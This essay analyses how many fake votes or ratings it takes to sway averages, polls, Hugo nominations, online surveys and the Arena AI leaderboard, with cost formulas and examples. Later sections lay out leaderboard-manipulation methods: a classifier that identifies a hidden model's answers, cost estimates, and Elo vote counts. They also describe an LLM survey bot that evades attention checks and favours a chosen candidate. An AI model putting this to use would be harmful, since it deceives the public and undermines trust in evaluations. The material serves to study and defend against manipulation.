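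The denominator is the distance between the target and the top of the scale, so the last few tenths of a star take many votes. Going from 4.7 to 4.9 takes 5-star ratings equal to twice the item's existing total, or 100 for an item with 50. Lowering an average from 4.0 to 3.8 with 1-star ratings takes only 0.2n/2.8 of them, which is 4 for an item with 50 ratings and 358 for one with 5,000.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) applies the same formula to ERC-8004, a standard for publishing ratings of AI agents on blockchains. The standard allows ratings so large that a single one can move an average to almost any value. Capping each rating prevents this, but anyone who can submit several ratings can still reach any target below the cap. The paper notes that the number of ratings needed grows in proportion to the number that already exist, which makes manipulation harder but not impossible.

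A site can instead use the median, the middle score when the ratings are put in order. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, in *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared it with the mean and found that the median may often be the better choice, because extreme or biased ratings strongly affect the mean. An extreme score moves the median no more than any other score on the same side of it. The number of ratings a manipulator needs therefore depends on how many existing ratings lie on each side of the target, as in a two-option poll. If 35 of an item's 50 ratings are four stars or lower and 15 are five stars, it takes 21 more five-star ratings to make the median 5. If the split is 26 to 24, it takes three. A median on a five-star scale can therefore stay the same through many false ratings and then jump by a whole star.

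### Many options and shortlists

When there are more options, each receives fewer votes, and the gaps between them usually shrink. Suppose 2,000 people vote and the leader has 20% more votes than its closest rival. With two options, the count is 1,091 to 909, and the rival needs 183 added votes to take the lead. With 20 options, the same relative lead might be 120 votes to 100, and the rival would need only 21.

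Adding options narrows the winner's lead even when people vote at random. If 2,000 people choose at random between two options, the winner leads by 36 votes on average. If they choose among 20, each option gets about 100 votes and the winner leads the runner-up by only about 5, so someone who only wants the leader to lose needs very few votes.

Making a particular unpopular option win is harder than just changing the winner. With 20 equally popular options, the one that happens to come last trails the winner by about 37 votes on average, seven or eight times the runner-up's deficit. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) analyses both tasks for a coalition of B voters. For many voting rules, the chance that the coalition can change the winner is of the order of B/√n, up to a maximum near one. For most scoring rules, the chance that it can make the last-placed of m options win is of the order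 of (B/√n)^(m−1). If B is a tenth of √n and there are four options, these chances are 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, ignoring constants. The second is smaller because so few votes can make the last option win only if all four are almost level.

Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, studied scoring rules with voters who choose at random. They found that the rules' resistance to manipulation with five or more options is quite different from the pattern with three or four, the cases researchers analyse most often, so small examples can be misleading.

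Many manipulators do not need first place. If a jury considers the ten most popular entries, an entry only has to overtake the one in tenth place. Suppose the leader of a contest has 400 votes, the tenth entry has 62 and the fourteenth has 50. The fourteenth needs 351 more votes to win, but only 13 more to reach the shortlist. Similarly, a Eurovision song only has to reach tenth place in a country's vote to earn a point from that country.

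Places below the top can also be valuable without a formal shortlist. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility* (Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas, 2016) describes how people choose a hotel on a review site. Visitors filter for features such as breakfast or a pool, then look at some of the remaining hotels, usually favouring those near the top. A hotel can therefore gain customers by moving up a few places, and after the filtering it may have only a handful of competitors to overtake.

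Some sites and programs use a fixed score as the cut-off, so there is no need to overtake anyone. With ratings from 0 to 100, an agent that has ten ratings and an average of 85 needs five top ratings to reach 90. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the median agent on each of three blockchains needed one extra top rating to reach that score, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. With a cut-off of 95, five were still enough for more than 60% of agents. These figures cover only sets of at least ten ratings that appeared to use the 0-to-100 scale.

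The table gives the number of adversarial votes needed under each rule, where n is the number of honest votes or ratings.

| Rule and situation | Votes needed | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins; leader ahead by a share d | Just over dn added, or dn/2 switched | In proportion to n |
| Most votes wins; two evenly matched options, independent voters | Typically about √n added, or half as many switched | √n |
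| Most votes wins; margins like those in the elections that Gelman and colleagues studied | Just over the margin | Roughly n^0.9 |
| Average score; rise of D from a mean of m, with top score M | nD/(M − m − D) top scores, rounded up | In proportion to n |
| Median score; move above a given value | Ratings at or below the value, minus ratings above it, plus one | In proportion to n if the split stays the same |
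| Shortlist by number of votes | Gap to the last qualifying option, plus one | In proportion to n if the percentages stay the same |

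## Evidence that votes with few participants are easier to sway

If the number of votes needed grows with turnout, a group of fixed size should succeed more often where fewer people vote. The best test would be one group trying to sway several votes of different sizes under the same rules. The 2015 Hugo Awards for science fiction came close to this. Two overlapping lists of recommended entries, covering almost every category, went out to much the same supporters, and the awards' organisers published the vote counts.

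### The 2015 Hugo nominations

Paying members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention choose the Hugo winners in two rounds. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five entries per category, and the five entries with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists in a second vote.

The writer Brad Torgersen published a list, or slate, called Sad Puppies. In *SAD PUPPIES 3* (2015), he called it a recommendation and urged members who agreed with it to nominate. Theodore Beale, an author and editor known as Vox Day, published a similar slate called Rabid Puppies. The science-fiction news site File 770 (2015) counted 61 finalists from the two slates and 24 from outside them.

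The table combines vote counts from *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015), published by Sasquan, that year's convention, with the slates recorded by the blogger edschweppe in *I read the Hugo nominees* (2015). It counts places on the first ballot Sasquan announced, before later withdrawals and disqualifications. An outside entry is one that neither slate named.

| Category | Ballots | Entries on the slates | Places taken | Votes for each slate finalist | Votes for best outside entry |
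|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1,827 | 6 | 3 | 263–387 | 279 |
| Film | 1,285 | 5 | 3 | 314–769 | 295 |
| Short story | 1,174 | 7 | 5 | 151–230 | 76 |
| Related work (mostly non-fiction) | 1,150 | 5 | 5 | 206–273 | 105 |
| Novella | 1,083 | 5 | 5 | 145–338 | 124 |
| Novelette | 1,031 | 5 | 5 | 165–267 | 72 |
| Television episode | 938 | 6 | 3 | 141–170 | 89 |
| Editor, short form | 870 | 5 | 5 | 162–279 | 149 |
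| New writer | 851 | 4 | 4 | 143–229 | 106 |
| Graphic story | 785 | 1 | 1 | 201 | 145 |
| Fan writer | 777 | 6 | 4 | 132–201 | 129 |
| Professional artist | 753 | 5 | 4 | 160–188 | 136 |
| Editor, long form | 712 | 5 | 5 | 166–368 | 96 |
| Fan podcast | 668 | 3 | 3 | 158–179 | 80 |
| Semi-professional magazine | 660 | 3 | 2 | 100–111 | 159 |
| Fan magazine | 576 | 4 | 4 | 119–208 | 68 |
| Fan artist | 296 | 0 | 0 | none | 48 |

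The last column is a better guide to how easy a category was to sway than the number of places taken, because the slates named fewer than five entries in some of the smallest categories. They took only three places for fan podcasts, for example, but they had named only three podcasts. To fill all five places, a slate needed five entries that each had more votes than the best outside entry.

By that measure, the two largest categories were the hardest to sway. *The Maze Runner*, a film on both slates, received 170 votes and missed the final because the last film to qualify had 204. In every category except Novel and Film, 170 votes would have beaten all the outside entries.

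### Turnout or scattered votes?

The fan blogger owlmoose (2015), in *2015 Hugo Awards Post-Mortem*, attributed the slates' success to low turnout. She estimated 250 to 300 slate voters and noted that their lead was more lopsided in small categories such as podcasts than in Novel. That comparison is correct, but Short Story doesn't fit the explanation, because it was just as lopsided as the podcast category despite having 76% more ballots. In both categories, the weakest slate finalist had about twice as many votes as the best non-slate entry.

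Short-story readers had spread their nominations over 728 entries, compared with 178 for podcasts. Quinn and Schneier (2016), in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*, use an invented example to explain the effect of scattered nominations. If 800 voters each nominate three of 20 good candidates, those candidates might each get between 80 and 160 votes. Another 200 voters, a fifth of the total, can then fill the whole shortlist by all nominating the same five candidates, which gives each of the five 200 votes.

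The same paper also uses anonymised ballots from 2015. In the Novelette category, about 300 people, or 29% of voters, nominated more slate entries than outside ones. Only 24% of the remaining voters, who numbered roughly 740, nominated any of the five most popular outside works. If their tastes had stayed as scattered, about 1,700 of them would have been needed to lift the best outside novelette above the weakest slate finalist.

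An entry's votes equal the number of ballots multiplied by the share of ballots that name it, so the effects of low turnout and scattered votes can be compared directly. The most popular novel not on a slate, Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Sword*, was on 15.3% of ballots, while the most popular short story not on a slate was on 6.5%. With the short story's share, Leckie's novel would have had about 118 votes instead of 279. If it had kept its own share but the novel category had drawn only as many ballots as the podcast category, it would have had about 102. The slates' fifth most popular novel had 199 votes, so either change would have let the slates shut out every other novel.

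In Short Story, higher turnout alone would not have put a non-slate story in the final. If the category had drawn as many ballots as Novel, the leading non-slate story would still have had about 118 votes, while the weakest slate finalist had 151. If that non-slate story had instead appeared on 15.3% of the existing ballots, it would have had about 179 votes and reached the final.

Scattering therefore explains the overall pattern better. Among the contested categories other than Novel and Film, the correlation between the number of ballots and the strength of outside entries was slightly negative. Turnout mattered most in Novel and Film, where many people voted and also agreed on a few favourites.

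Support for the slates varied less than these comparisons might suggest. Quinn's *E Pluribus Hugo Tested With Anonymized 2015 Data* puts the number of mostly-slate ballots at around 300 in a typical category. Slate supporters could easily vote in obscure categories without knowing the field, while other members often left those categories blank.

Quinn and Schneier also simulated slates of different sizes by adding invented ballots to the real 2014 nominations in six categories. When the added voters all named the same five entries, those entries reliably took three of the five places once the added voters made up 10.5% of all voters (about 117 for every 1,000 honest ones), and all five places at 19% (about 235 per 1,000). A bloc as loosely disciplined as the real one needed 14% of voters for three places and 39% for all five. Because these thresholds are percentages, the number of people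 needed rises in proportion to turnout if honest voters' choices stay equally scattered.

The categories differ in other ways too. Novel is the most prestigious, which attracts more honest voters but also gives campaigners more reason to focus on it. Some slate entries were popular in their own right, and *Guardians of the Galaxy*, with 769 nominations, would almost certainly have reached the final without a slate. The same few hundred people also voted in most categories, so the sixteen results in the table are far from independent. Comparing them can't show how much supervision matters, because the same officials supervised every category.

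### The final vote

The slates' success attracted wide attention, and turnout rose. The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Awards* (2015) lists 2,122 nominating ballots and 5,950 final ballots, even though members of three years' conventions could nominate and only members of the 2015 convention could vote in the final. Voters could rank "No Award" above any finalist. According to *2015 Hugo Award Winners Announced* (2015), "No Award" won five categories, as many as in all previous years combined. Every finalist in those five categories had come from the slates.

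*Guardians of the Galaxy* was the only slate entry to win. From the Heart of Europe's *Hugo Awards 2015* (2015) found that no slate entry outside the film and television categories finished ahead of No Award. Four winners reached the ballot only because slate entries withdrew or were ineligible. Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* replaced a novel whose author withdrew, and Thomas Olde Heuvelt's "The Day the World Turned Upside Down" replaced an ineligible novelette. The fan writer Laura J. Mixon replaced a slate nominee who declined, and an episode of *Orphan Black* replaced an ineligible episode from the Rabid Puppies slate.

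Fantasy-Faction's *2015 Hugo Awards* (2015) pointed out that a few hundred votes secured a nomination but winning took a few thousand. The Novella results suggest, however, that higher turnout wasn't what defeated the slates. In the nominations, the most popular slate novellas were on 31% of ballots. In the final, with almost five times as many voters, the five slate novellas together were the first choice of 35%. That isn't an exact measure of the slates' support, because some of those voters had probably read the finalists and liked one of them. The slates' opponents were a majority in both rounds. They lost the first because they had scattered their votes over about 200 novellas, and won the second because 65% of voters put No Award first.

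Visibility seems to have helped mainly because it made the slates' opponents aware of them. The opponents could respond only because the awards had a second round and an option that let voters reject every finalist. A poll with one round and no such option gives opponents less chance to respond.

Turnout rose in the 2016 Hugo nominations, but opponents of the slate had no single option to unite behind. File 770 (2016) reported 4,032 nominating ballots, 90% more than the year before. *Measuring The Rabid Puppies Slate's Impact on the Final Hugo Ballot* (File 770) found that the slate still initially placed 64 of its 81 recommendations (79%) on the final ballot, compared with 81% for the two slates together in 2015.

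In several categories in 2015, slate finalists had at least twice as many votes as the best outside entry, so doubling the number of outside voters would at best have closed the gap. The comparison with 2016 is imperfect because the number of slate voters may have changed, and the 2016 slate included some works with many admirers outside the slate's supporters, such as Neil Gaiman's *The Sandman: Overture*.

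### School boards and bestseller lists

Local elections provide an independent test, with an organised group that campaigns openly and legally. Some US school districts elect their boards on the same day as national elections, while others use a separate date, when far fewer people vote. Teachers and their unions have a strong interest in the result because the board sets teachers' pay. The political scientist Sarah Anzia argued in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011) that such groups vote whatever the date and so gain influence when others stay at home. She found that districts with separate elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more.

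Districts that hold separate elections might differ in other ways that affect pay. Anzia addressed this in *The Election Timing Effect* (2012) by studying a change in Texas law that led about a fifth of the state's school districts to move their elections to the same day as national ones. Boards in those districts then gave teachers smaller average raises than boards elsewhere in the state. This is better evidence that turnout matters than the Hugo results, because the same districts went from low turnout to high. But the study measured what boards did, so it can't show how many votes the unions controlled or how many they needed.

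Bestseller lists for obscure categories are an extreme case of low turnout. In 2016 the book marketer Brent Underwood published a photograph of his own foot as an e-book on Amazon and assigned it to such categories. He reported that three sales made it a number-one bestseller in one of them. Amazon updates its category rankings frequently and gives recent sales more weight, so Underwood had to outsell only a few books over a short period. Three sales would hardly have affected the ranking of all books. This is a single demonstration, but it required only a category with very few sales, not a large group of buyers or sales scattered among many competing books.

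### Famous polls with small samples

National polls before an American presidential election are highly visible, but each may have fewer participants than the Hugo nominations for Best Novel. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS), Westwood (2025) calculated how many AI-generated responses it would have taken to change the results of such polls.

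Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, first built a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an invented person. Each invented person had an age, education, income and home state, and the program stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. When instructed to favour the Republicans, it chose their candidate for 2028 in 97.3% of trials, up from 38.3% without the instruction, while still reporting its assigned party affiliation.

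He then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 responses, all for the same candidate, would have changed who was leading. Adding between 55 and 97 would have given the new leader an advantage larger than the poll's margin of error. Dartmouth put the cost at about five cents per response, so even 52 would have cost less than $3.

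These numbers are small because the samples are small and the race was close. A candidate who leads by two percentage points among 1,599 people is ahead by about 32 respondents. In the election, Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 2.3 million. Millions of people may read about a poll, but the pollster still interviews only about 1,600, so publicity doesn't increase the number of false responses needed.

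Westwood calculated the effect of the added responses but did not try to place any in a real election poll. Surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed, but many pollsters draw respondents from panels of registered members, which makes placing responses harder than answering one survey. If a pollster chose 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, a manipulator who wanted 52 of the places would need about 3,250 accounts. Westwood acknowledges that a manipulator's accounts would have to be selected, and that polls that recruit by random telephone number or postal address are probably immune.

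Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey doesn't show that a program could stay on a panel that tracks its members' identities, devices and past behaviour. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from testing his claims. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected their letter. Their main objection is still sound, and it also applies to the five-cent figure, which leaves out the work of creating accounts and keeping them on a panel.

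More recent tests support both sides to some extent. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a survey on seven platforms and also gave it to people in person. They counted respondents as possibly automated if any of five tests flagged them. The share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% in person. Some of the flagged respondents may have been people who looked up or pasted answers. Most of the rest probably wanted the fee and had no reason to favour the same candidate.

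The researchers also asked outside experts to build programs that could take the survey without being caught. The tests flagged every run of the six programs built without knowledge of the survey's contents. Another program, whose designer knew all five tests, escaped detection every time, although it did not try to get past one of them. Each run cost $6.23, while human participants received $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money by taking surveys this way. A political manipulator doesn't need to make money, however, and 52 responses at that price would cost about $324, though learning which tests a pollster used would be harder than paying for the responses.

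Visibility can protect a poll if it leads people to check the result. Before a presidential election, analysts compare dozens of polls, so one that differs sharply from the rest attracts suspicion. A less prominent issue may have only one recent poll, with nothing to compare it to. Even when there are many polls, comparison can miss manipulation. In Westwood's simulation of ten polls in a close race, adding fewer than 30 false responses to each of five polls turned a narrow lead in the average into a near tie, and none of the five looked unusual.

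## What votes cost and what winning is worth

Besides producing false votes, someone who wants to change a result may have to buy accounts and prepare the attack. The attack makes financial sense only if winning is worth more than the total cost.

### Accounts, actions and set-up

The simplest way to estimate the bill is a formula from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, here with different letters:

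attack cost = ⌈k/m⌉ × a + k × c + s

The attacker takes k actions. Each account costs a and can be used for at most m actions, each action costs c, and s is a one-off set-up cost. The brackets around k/m mean rounding up, because the attacker can't buy part of an account. In an open poll, an action is a vote. On a pairwise leaderboard, an action is a prompt the attacker sends, and most prompts lead to no vote because the model the attacker wants to promote appears in few battles.

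Because Arena hides the models' names, the main set-up cost is training a program to recognise the target model's answers. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt. At the highest rates they paid, these cost 12.8 cents for a commercial model and 4.6 cents for an open one. Ten commercial and twenty open models therefore cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

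On a site with no defences, one account can vote without limit and each action costs almost nothing, so the $440 is nearly the whole cost whether the attacker casts a hundred votes or ten thousand. An attack on the real Arena would have cost more, because the site already had bot detection and a filter for answers that revealed a model's name. Defences work by making accounts or actions more expensive, or by limiting how much one account can do.

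A developer promoting its own model can prepare more cheaply than an outsider because it knows the training data and can record the model's answers. The formula leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of exposure, which can matter more than all the costs it includes.

### A small poll and a large one

Suppose an open poll allows one vote per account, an account costs 25 cents, casting a vote costs one cent, and a program to do the voting costs $50. These prices are invented. The vote counts are the numbers needed to overturn either a 10-point lead or the lead that typically arises by chance between two equally popular options.

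| Poll | Honest votes | Added votes | Total cost | Cost per added vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10-point lead | 200 | 21 | $55 | $2.64 |
| Large, evenly divided | 2,000,000 | 1,415 | $418 | $0.30 |
| Large, 10-point lead | 2,000,000 | 200,001 | $52,050 | $0.26 |

With a 10-point lead, the large poll takes about 9,500 times as many added votes as the small one but costs only about 940 times as much, because the program accounts for 90% of the small poll's cost. Someone who used the same program in a hundred small polls would pay about $6 for each, and a few friends voting by hand wouldn't need the program.

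### What fake accounts cost

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone before opening an account. Vendors sell the use of phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

The price of a verification varies widely between countries. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. At these prices, 200,001 verifications would cost about $16,000 in Russia and $986,000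 in Japan. Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Buying a verification doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, an average price of 26 cents becomes about $1.24 per verified account at the lower success rate and at most 29 cents at the higher one. The buyer must then use the account without the platform noticing and closing it.

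Anyone manipulating a poll that requires no account avoids this cost. Prices also depend heavily on the type of action. The university also cites a 2022 study, co-written by one of the same researchers, which found that about ten euros bought either 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post.

### Volunteers and hired voters

Volunteers charge nothing, and they often have real accounts that a site has little reason to distrust. A popular call for votes can also bring in more of them than most manipulators would be willing to buy. Matching the 70,000 likes on the Kodiak Walmart's page with fake accounts at ten cents each would have cost $7,000.

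But not all volunteers follow instructions. Judging by the thresholds in Quinn and Schneier's Hugo simulations, volunteers who followed the slate as loosely as its real supporters did would have needed nearly three times as many voters to fill a whole shortlist as fake accounts that followed it exactly. Precise tasks are even harder for volunteers, and the users who spelled out a message in *Time*'s ranking relied mostly on programs.

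Volunteers also run out. Someone with 300 willing followers cannot get 3,000 votes from them if each may vote only once, while someone with money can usually buy more accounts. Followers who will click once for a joke may not come back every day for a month. Recruiting more volunteers can be expensive, as Israel's Eurovision advertising showed, and a public appeal can alert the other side.

A manipulator can also pay real people to vote, which carries a lower risk of detection than using fake accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating* concedes that a site could hardly stop a wealthy attacker who hired many users to vote within its rules. If each person charged $1, which is what Zhang and colleagues paid their human survey participants, overturning the 10-point lead in the large poll would cost about $200,000, nearly four times as much as with fake accounts.

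### How visibility raises the cost

Visibility usually brings more honest voters, which tends to widen the margin. It also brings journalists, losing candidates and other people with a reason to check the result. If the organiser removes a share r of the false votes, and a rival campaign adds R votes for the leader, the number of votes a manipulator needs rises from K to

(K + R)/(1 − r)

In the large poll with the 10-point lead, K is 200,001. If a rival adds 100,000 votes and the organiser removes half of the manipulator's votes, the manipulator needs 600,002 votes, and the cost rises from about $52,000 to $156,000. A rival campaign is less likely in an obscure poll because fewer people care about the result.

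Checking also raises the chance of exposure, which matters far more to some manipulators than to others. The 4chan users who rigged *Time*'s poll wanted people to notice. A restaurant that bought votes to win a local award would lose customers if the newspaper found out, and an AI company might lose contracts. Suppose first place on a leaderboard would bring a developer $1 million, but rigging it carries a 1% chance of a scandal costing $200 million. The expected loss from exposure is $2 million, twice the prize, so the developer should expect to lose money even if the votes are free.

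### How effort follows the prize

Visibility raises the value of winning as well as the cost. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a model of contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. He was thinking of companies lobbying a government for a privilege such as a monopoly, but the mathematics also applies to campaigns for first place in a vote.

In the simplest version, N rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Nobody gets their money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one rival spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected gain is

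Vx/(x + Y) − x

Each extra dollar adds a little less to the chance of winning than the one before. The rival should stop when the next dollar would add only a dollar's worth of chance, which happens when

VY/(x + Y)² = 1

Equal rivals all spend the same amount, so Y = (N − 1)x. Substituting this into the equation gives x = (N − 1)V/N² for each rival and, for all N together,

total spending = (N − 1)V/N

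Two rivals for a $1,000 prize spend $250 each, or $500 in total. Ten rivals spend $90 each, or $900 in total. Spending is proportional to the prize, so for a $1 million prize every amount is a thousand times larger. As more rivals join, total spending approaches the prize's full value.

Rivals are rarely equal, and a large difference reduces total spending. If one of two rivals values first place at $1,000 and the other at only $250, the model predicts that they will spend $200 in total, compared with $500 if both valued it at $1,000.

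The spending in Tullock's contest also includes honest effort. A developer that pays for a better model is competing for first place, as is one that pays for votes. Tullock's theory therefore predicts that effort rises with the value of the prize, but not how much of that effort will be cheating. That depends on whether false votes raise the chance of winning more than honest work does for the same money, after allowing for the risk of exposure.

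Prices of fake accounts are some evidence that demand for them rises with the stakes. The University of Cambridge researchers examined eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display phone numbers, so a campaign needs numbers from the country that is voting, while a Facebook account from anywhere will do. This is plausible, but prices alone cannot show who bought the accounts or what they did with them.

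### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable on average when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that it changes the result, V is what winning is worth to the attacker, and C is the attack cost, including the expected loss from exposure. A prominent vote can have a much higher C than an obscure one and still be the better target, if V is higher by a larger factor or p has not fallen too far.

In the table's small poll, a successful attack costs about 28 cents per honest voter. In the large poll with the same percentage lead, it costs 2.6 cents. Suppose winning is worth ten cents per honest voter in both polls, the attack is sure to work, and the attacker loses nothing if exposed. Winning the small poll is then worth $20, so the $55 attack would lose money. Winning the large poll is worth $200,000, so the attack would make a profit of almost $148,000.

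Tullock's formula can also show how much a single manipulator should spend. Let B be the amount that would give the manipulator an even chance against the honest votes and the organiser's checks. If spending x gives a chance of success of x/(x + B), the most profitable amount is

x = √(VB) − B

as long as V is greater than B. Otherwise the manipulator should spend nothing. Suppose that in an obscure contest V is $400 and B is $100. The manipulator spends $100 and has an even chance of winning. In a prominent contest where V is $40,000 and B is $2,500, the manipulator spends $7,500 and wins three times out of four. An even chance costs 25 times as much in the prominent contest, but the manipulator spends 75 times as much. If the prominent contest's prize were only $2,000, it would not be worth attacking at all.

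The value of winning most easily exceeds the cost of the votes needed when many people see a result but few vote. A news article about a ranking can reach a million readers without adding any honest votes. A close race has a similar effect, because a small number of votes may be enough to change the result even when turnout is high.

Small polls can also be worth attacking. A local "best restaurant" award may have only a few hundred voters and still bring the winner thousands of dollars in business. Someone who manipulates polls only for fun has no financial prize to weigh against the cost, and will usually choose a poll that is easy to sway or one that many people will see.

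### What first place on Arena is worth

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that the rankings also influence funding. Yupp, the only other startup built on crowd votes between AI models, closed in March 2026, as The Next Web reported, so this attention is concentrated on Arena.

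Arena has become a substantial business as a result. In January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation in the funding round announced the previous May (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

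Its revenue comes from selling analysis of models' performance to AI developers and other companies, a service it launched in September 2025. Annualised revenue, the yearly total at the current rate, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur.

These figures show how much investors and customers value Arena, but not how much a developer gains from ranking first. That gain is harder to estimate, because a model good enough to come near the top would attract customers anyway. Arena can spend some of its revenue on defences, and it has a reason to, since a ranking that people no longer trusted would be hard to sell. However, some of its customers are companies it ranks.

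The value of a place probably rises much faster than the cost of reaching it towards the top of the ranking. In the simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, lifting an obscure model from 129th place to 125th took 24,000 prompts, of which 381 led to votes. Lifting another model from fifth place to first took 206,000 prompts and 3,127 votes. If an account costs 26 cents and can send 100 prompts, and each prompt costs one cent, the first attack costs about $740 and the second about $3,040, including the $440 set-up. Hardly anyone would pay $740 for 125th place, but first place could easily be worth thousands of times that to a developer. Arena's filters would raise both costs.

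### Betting on the ranking

Someone with no connection to an AI developer can also profit from a false ranking. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, a share in an outcome pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket uses Arena to settle several markets on which company has the best AI model. For example, *Will Alibaba have the top AI model on October 31* paid out according to the highest score in Arena's text ranking at noon, New York time, on 31 October 2025.

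That question was minor, with 347 people trading $37,000. A month later, 1,302 people traded $514,000 on whether xAI would lead, according to Polymarket's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November*. The whole market for January 2026, with 25 possible answers, reached $29.0 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December* lists only $2.0 million in trades on the previous month's question about second place. The months differ, but the gap suggests that far more money depends on first place than on second.

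A manipulator could win only a fraction of these totals. The totals include every resale of a share, and a bettor can win only as much as other people will stake on the other side. In the January market, $7.5 million of the trading was on whether the Chinese company Meituan would win, which it did not.

Even so, the possible profit is large compared with the $440 set-up. Suppose a bettor pays $10,000 for 50,000 shares in a company, an average of 20 cents each, when the company's true chance of leading is 20%. Without false votes, the bettor expects to break even. If false votes raise the chance to 50%, the shares are worth $25,000 on average, so the attack is profitable on average if it costs less than $15,000. The bettor still loses the $10,000 half the time. A larger bet would push up the share price and reduce the profit on each share.

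The payout rules make small changes in the ranking valuable. A bet on first place pays in full however narrow the lead, and the leader on Arena was only a few points ahead in autumn 2026. In Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, if two models are still tied on their exact scores, the alphabetical order of the companies' names decides. A false ranking also only needs to last until Polymarket checks the table, so a correction the next day might come too late.

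A bettor has no customers to lose, and so may fear exposure less than a developer would. At least one bettor has already been accused of rigging Arena's votes. But traders who bet on a different company will lose money if the false votes succeed, so they have an incentive to watch for and report anything suspicious, or to add false votes of their own.

Bets on AI rankings remained popular in autumn 2026. In mid-October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Anthropic 23%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026).

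Some betting markets pay out based on test scores, which a bettor cannot change with fake accounts. The betting exchange Kalshi offers a contract on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a set of automatically marked tests, at the end of 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains that LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot simply memorise the answers. A developer could still tune a model to do well on the tests.

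## How many votes move an AI model up a leaderboard

Each false vote for a model on Arena adds a win to its record. How much that win raises its rating depends mostly on how many battles the model has already had.

### A rule of thumb

Suppose a model has had n battles and won w of them, with each tie counting as half a win. Suppose also that its opponents are all about equally strong and that their ratings stay fixed. The Bradley–Terry model then puts it

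173.7 × ln(w/(n − w))

Elo points above those opponents, or below them if it has lost more often than it has won. When a manipulator adds k wins, the number of losses stays the same and the rating rises by

173.7 × ln(1 + k/w)

For a small k this is close to 173.7k/w. A model that wins about half its battles has w = n/2, so

rise in rating ≈ 347k/n

Adding wins equal to 1% of a model's battles raises its rating by about 3.5 points, whether it has had a thousand battles or a hundred thousand. A model with 20,000 battles needs roughly 580 added wins to rise 10 points.

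Similar reasoning gives the size of the error bar, the ± figure that Arena prints next to each rating. If a model is exactly as strong as its opponents, its number of wins in n battles varies by chance with a standard deviation of √n/2. Turning one loss into a win moves the rating by about 695/n points, twice as much as adding a win. The rating therefore has a standard deviation of about 347/√n, and 95% of the time chance moves it by less than

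680/√n

points in either direction. Setting 347k/n equal to 680/√n gives k ≈ 2√n, so about 2√n added wins move a model past its own error bar.

| Battles so far | Error bar | Added wins for 10 points | Added wins to pass the error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±22 | 30 | 60 |
| 5,000 | ±10 | 140 | 140 |
| 20,000 | ±4.8 | 580 | 280 |
| 80,000 | ±2.4 | 2,300 | 550 |

The number of wins a model needs to close a fixed gap in score grows in proportion to the number of battles. The number it needs to move its score by more than the error bar grows only with the square root of the number of battles, as in an open poll between two evenly matched options.

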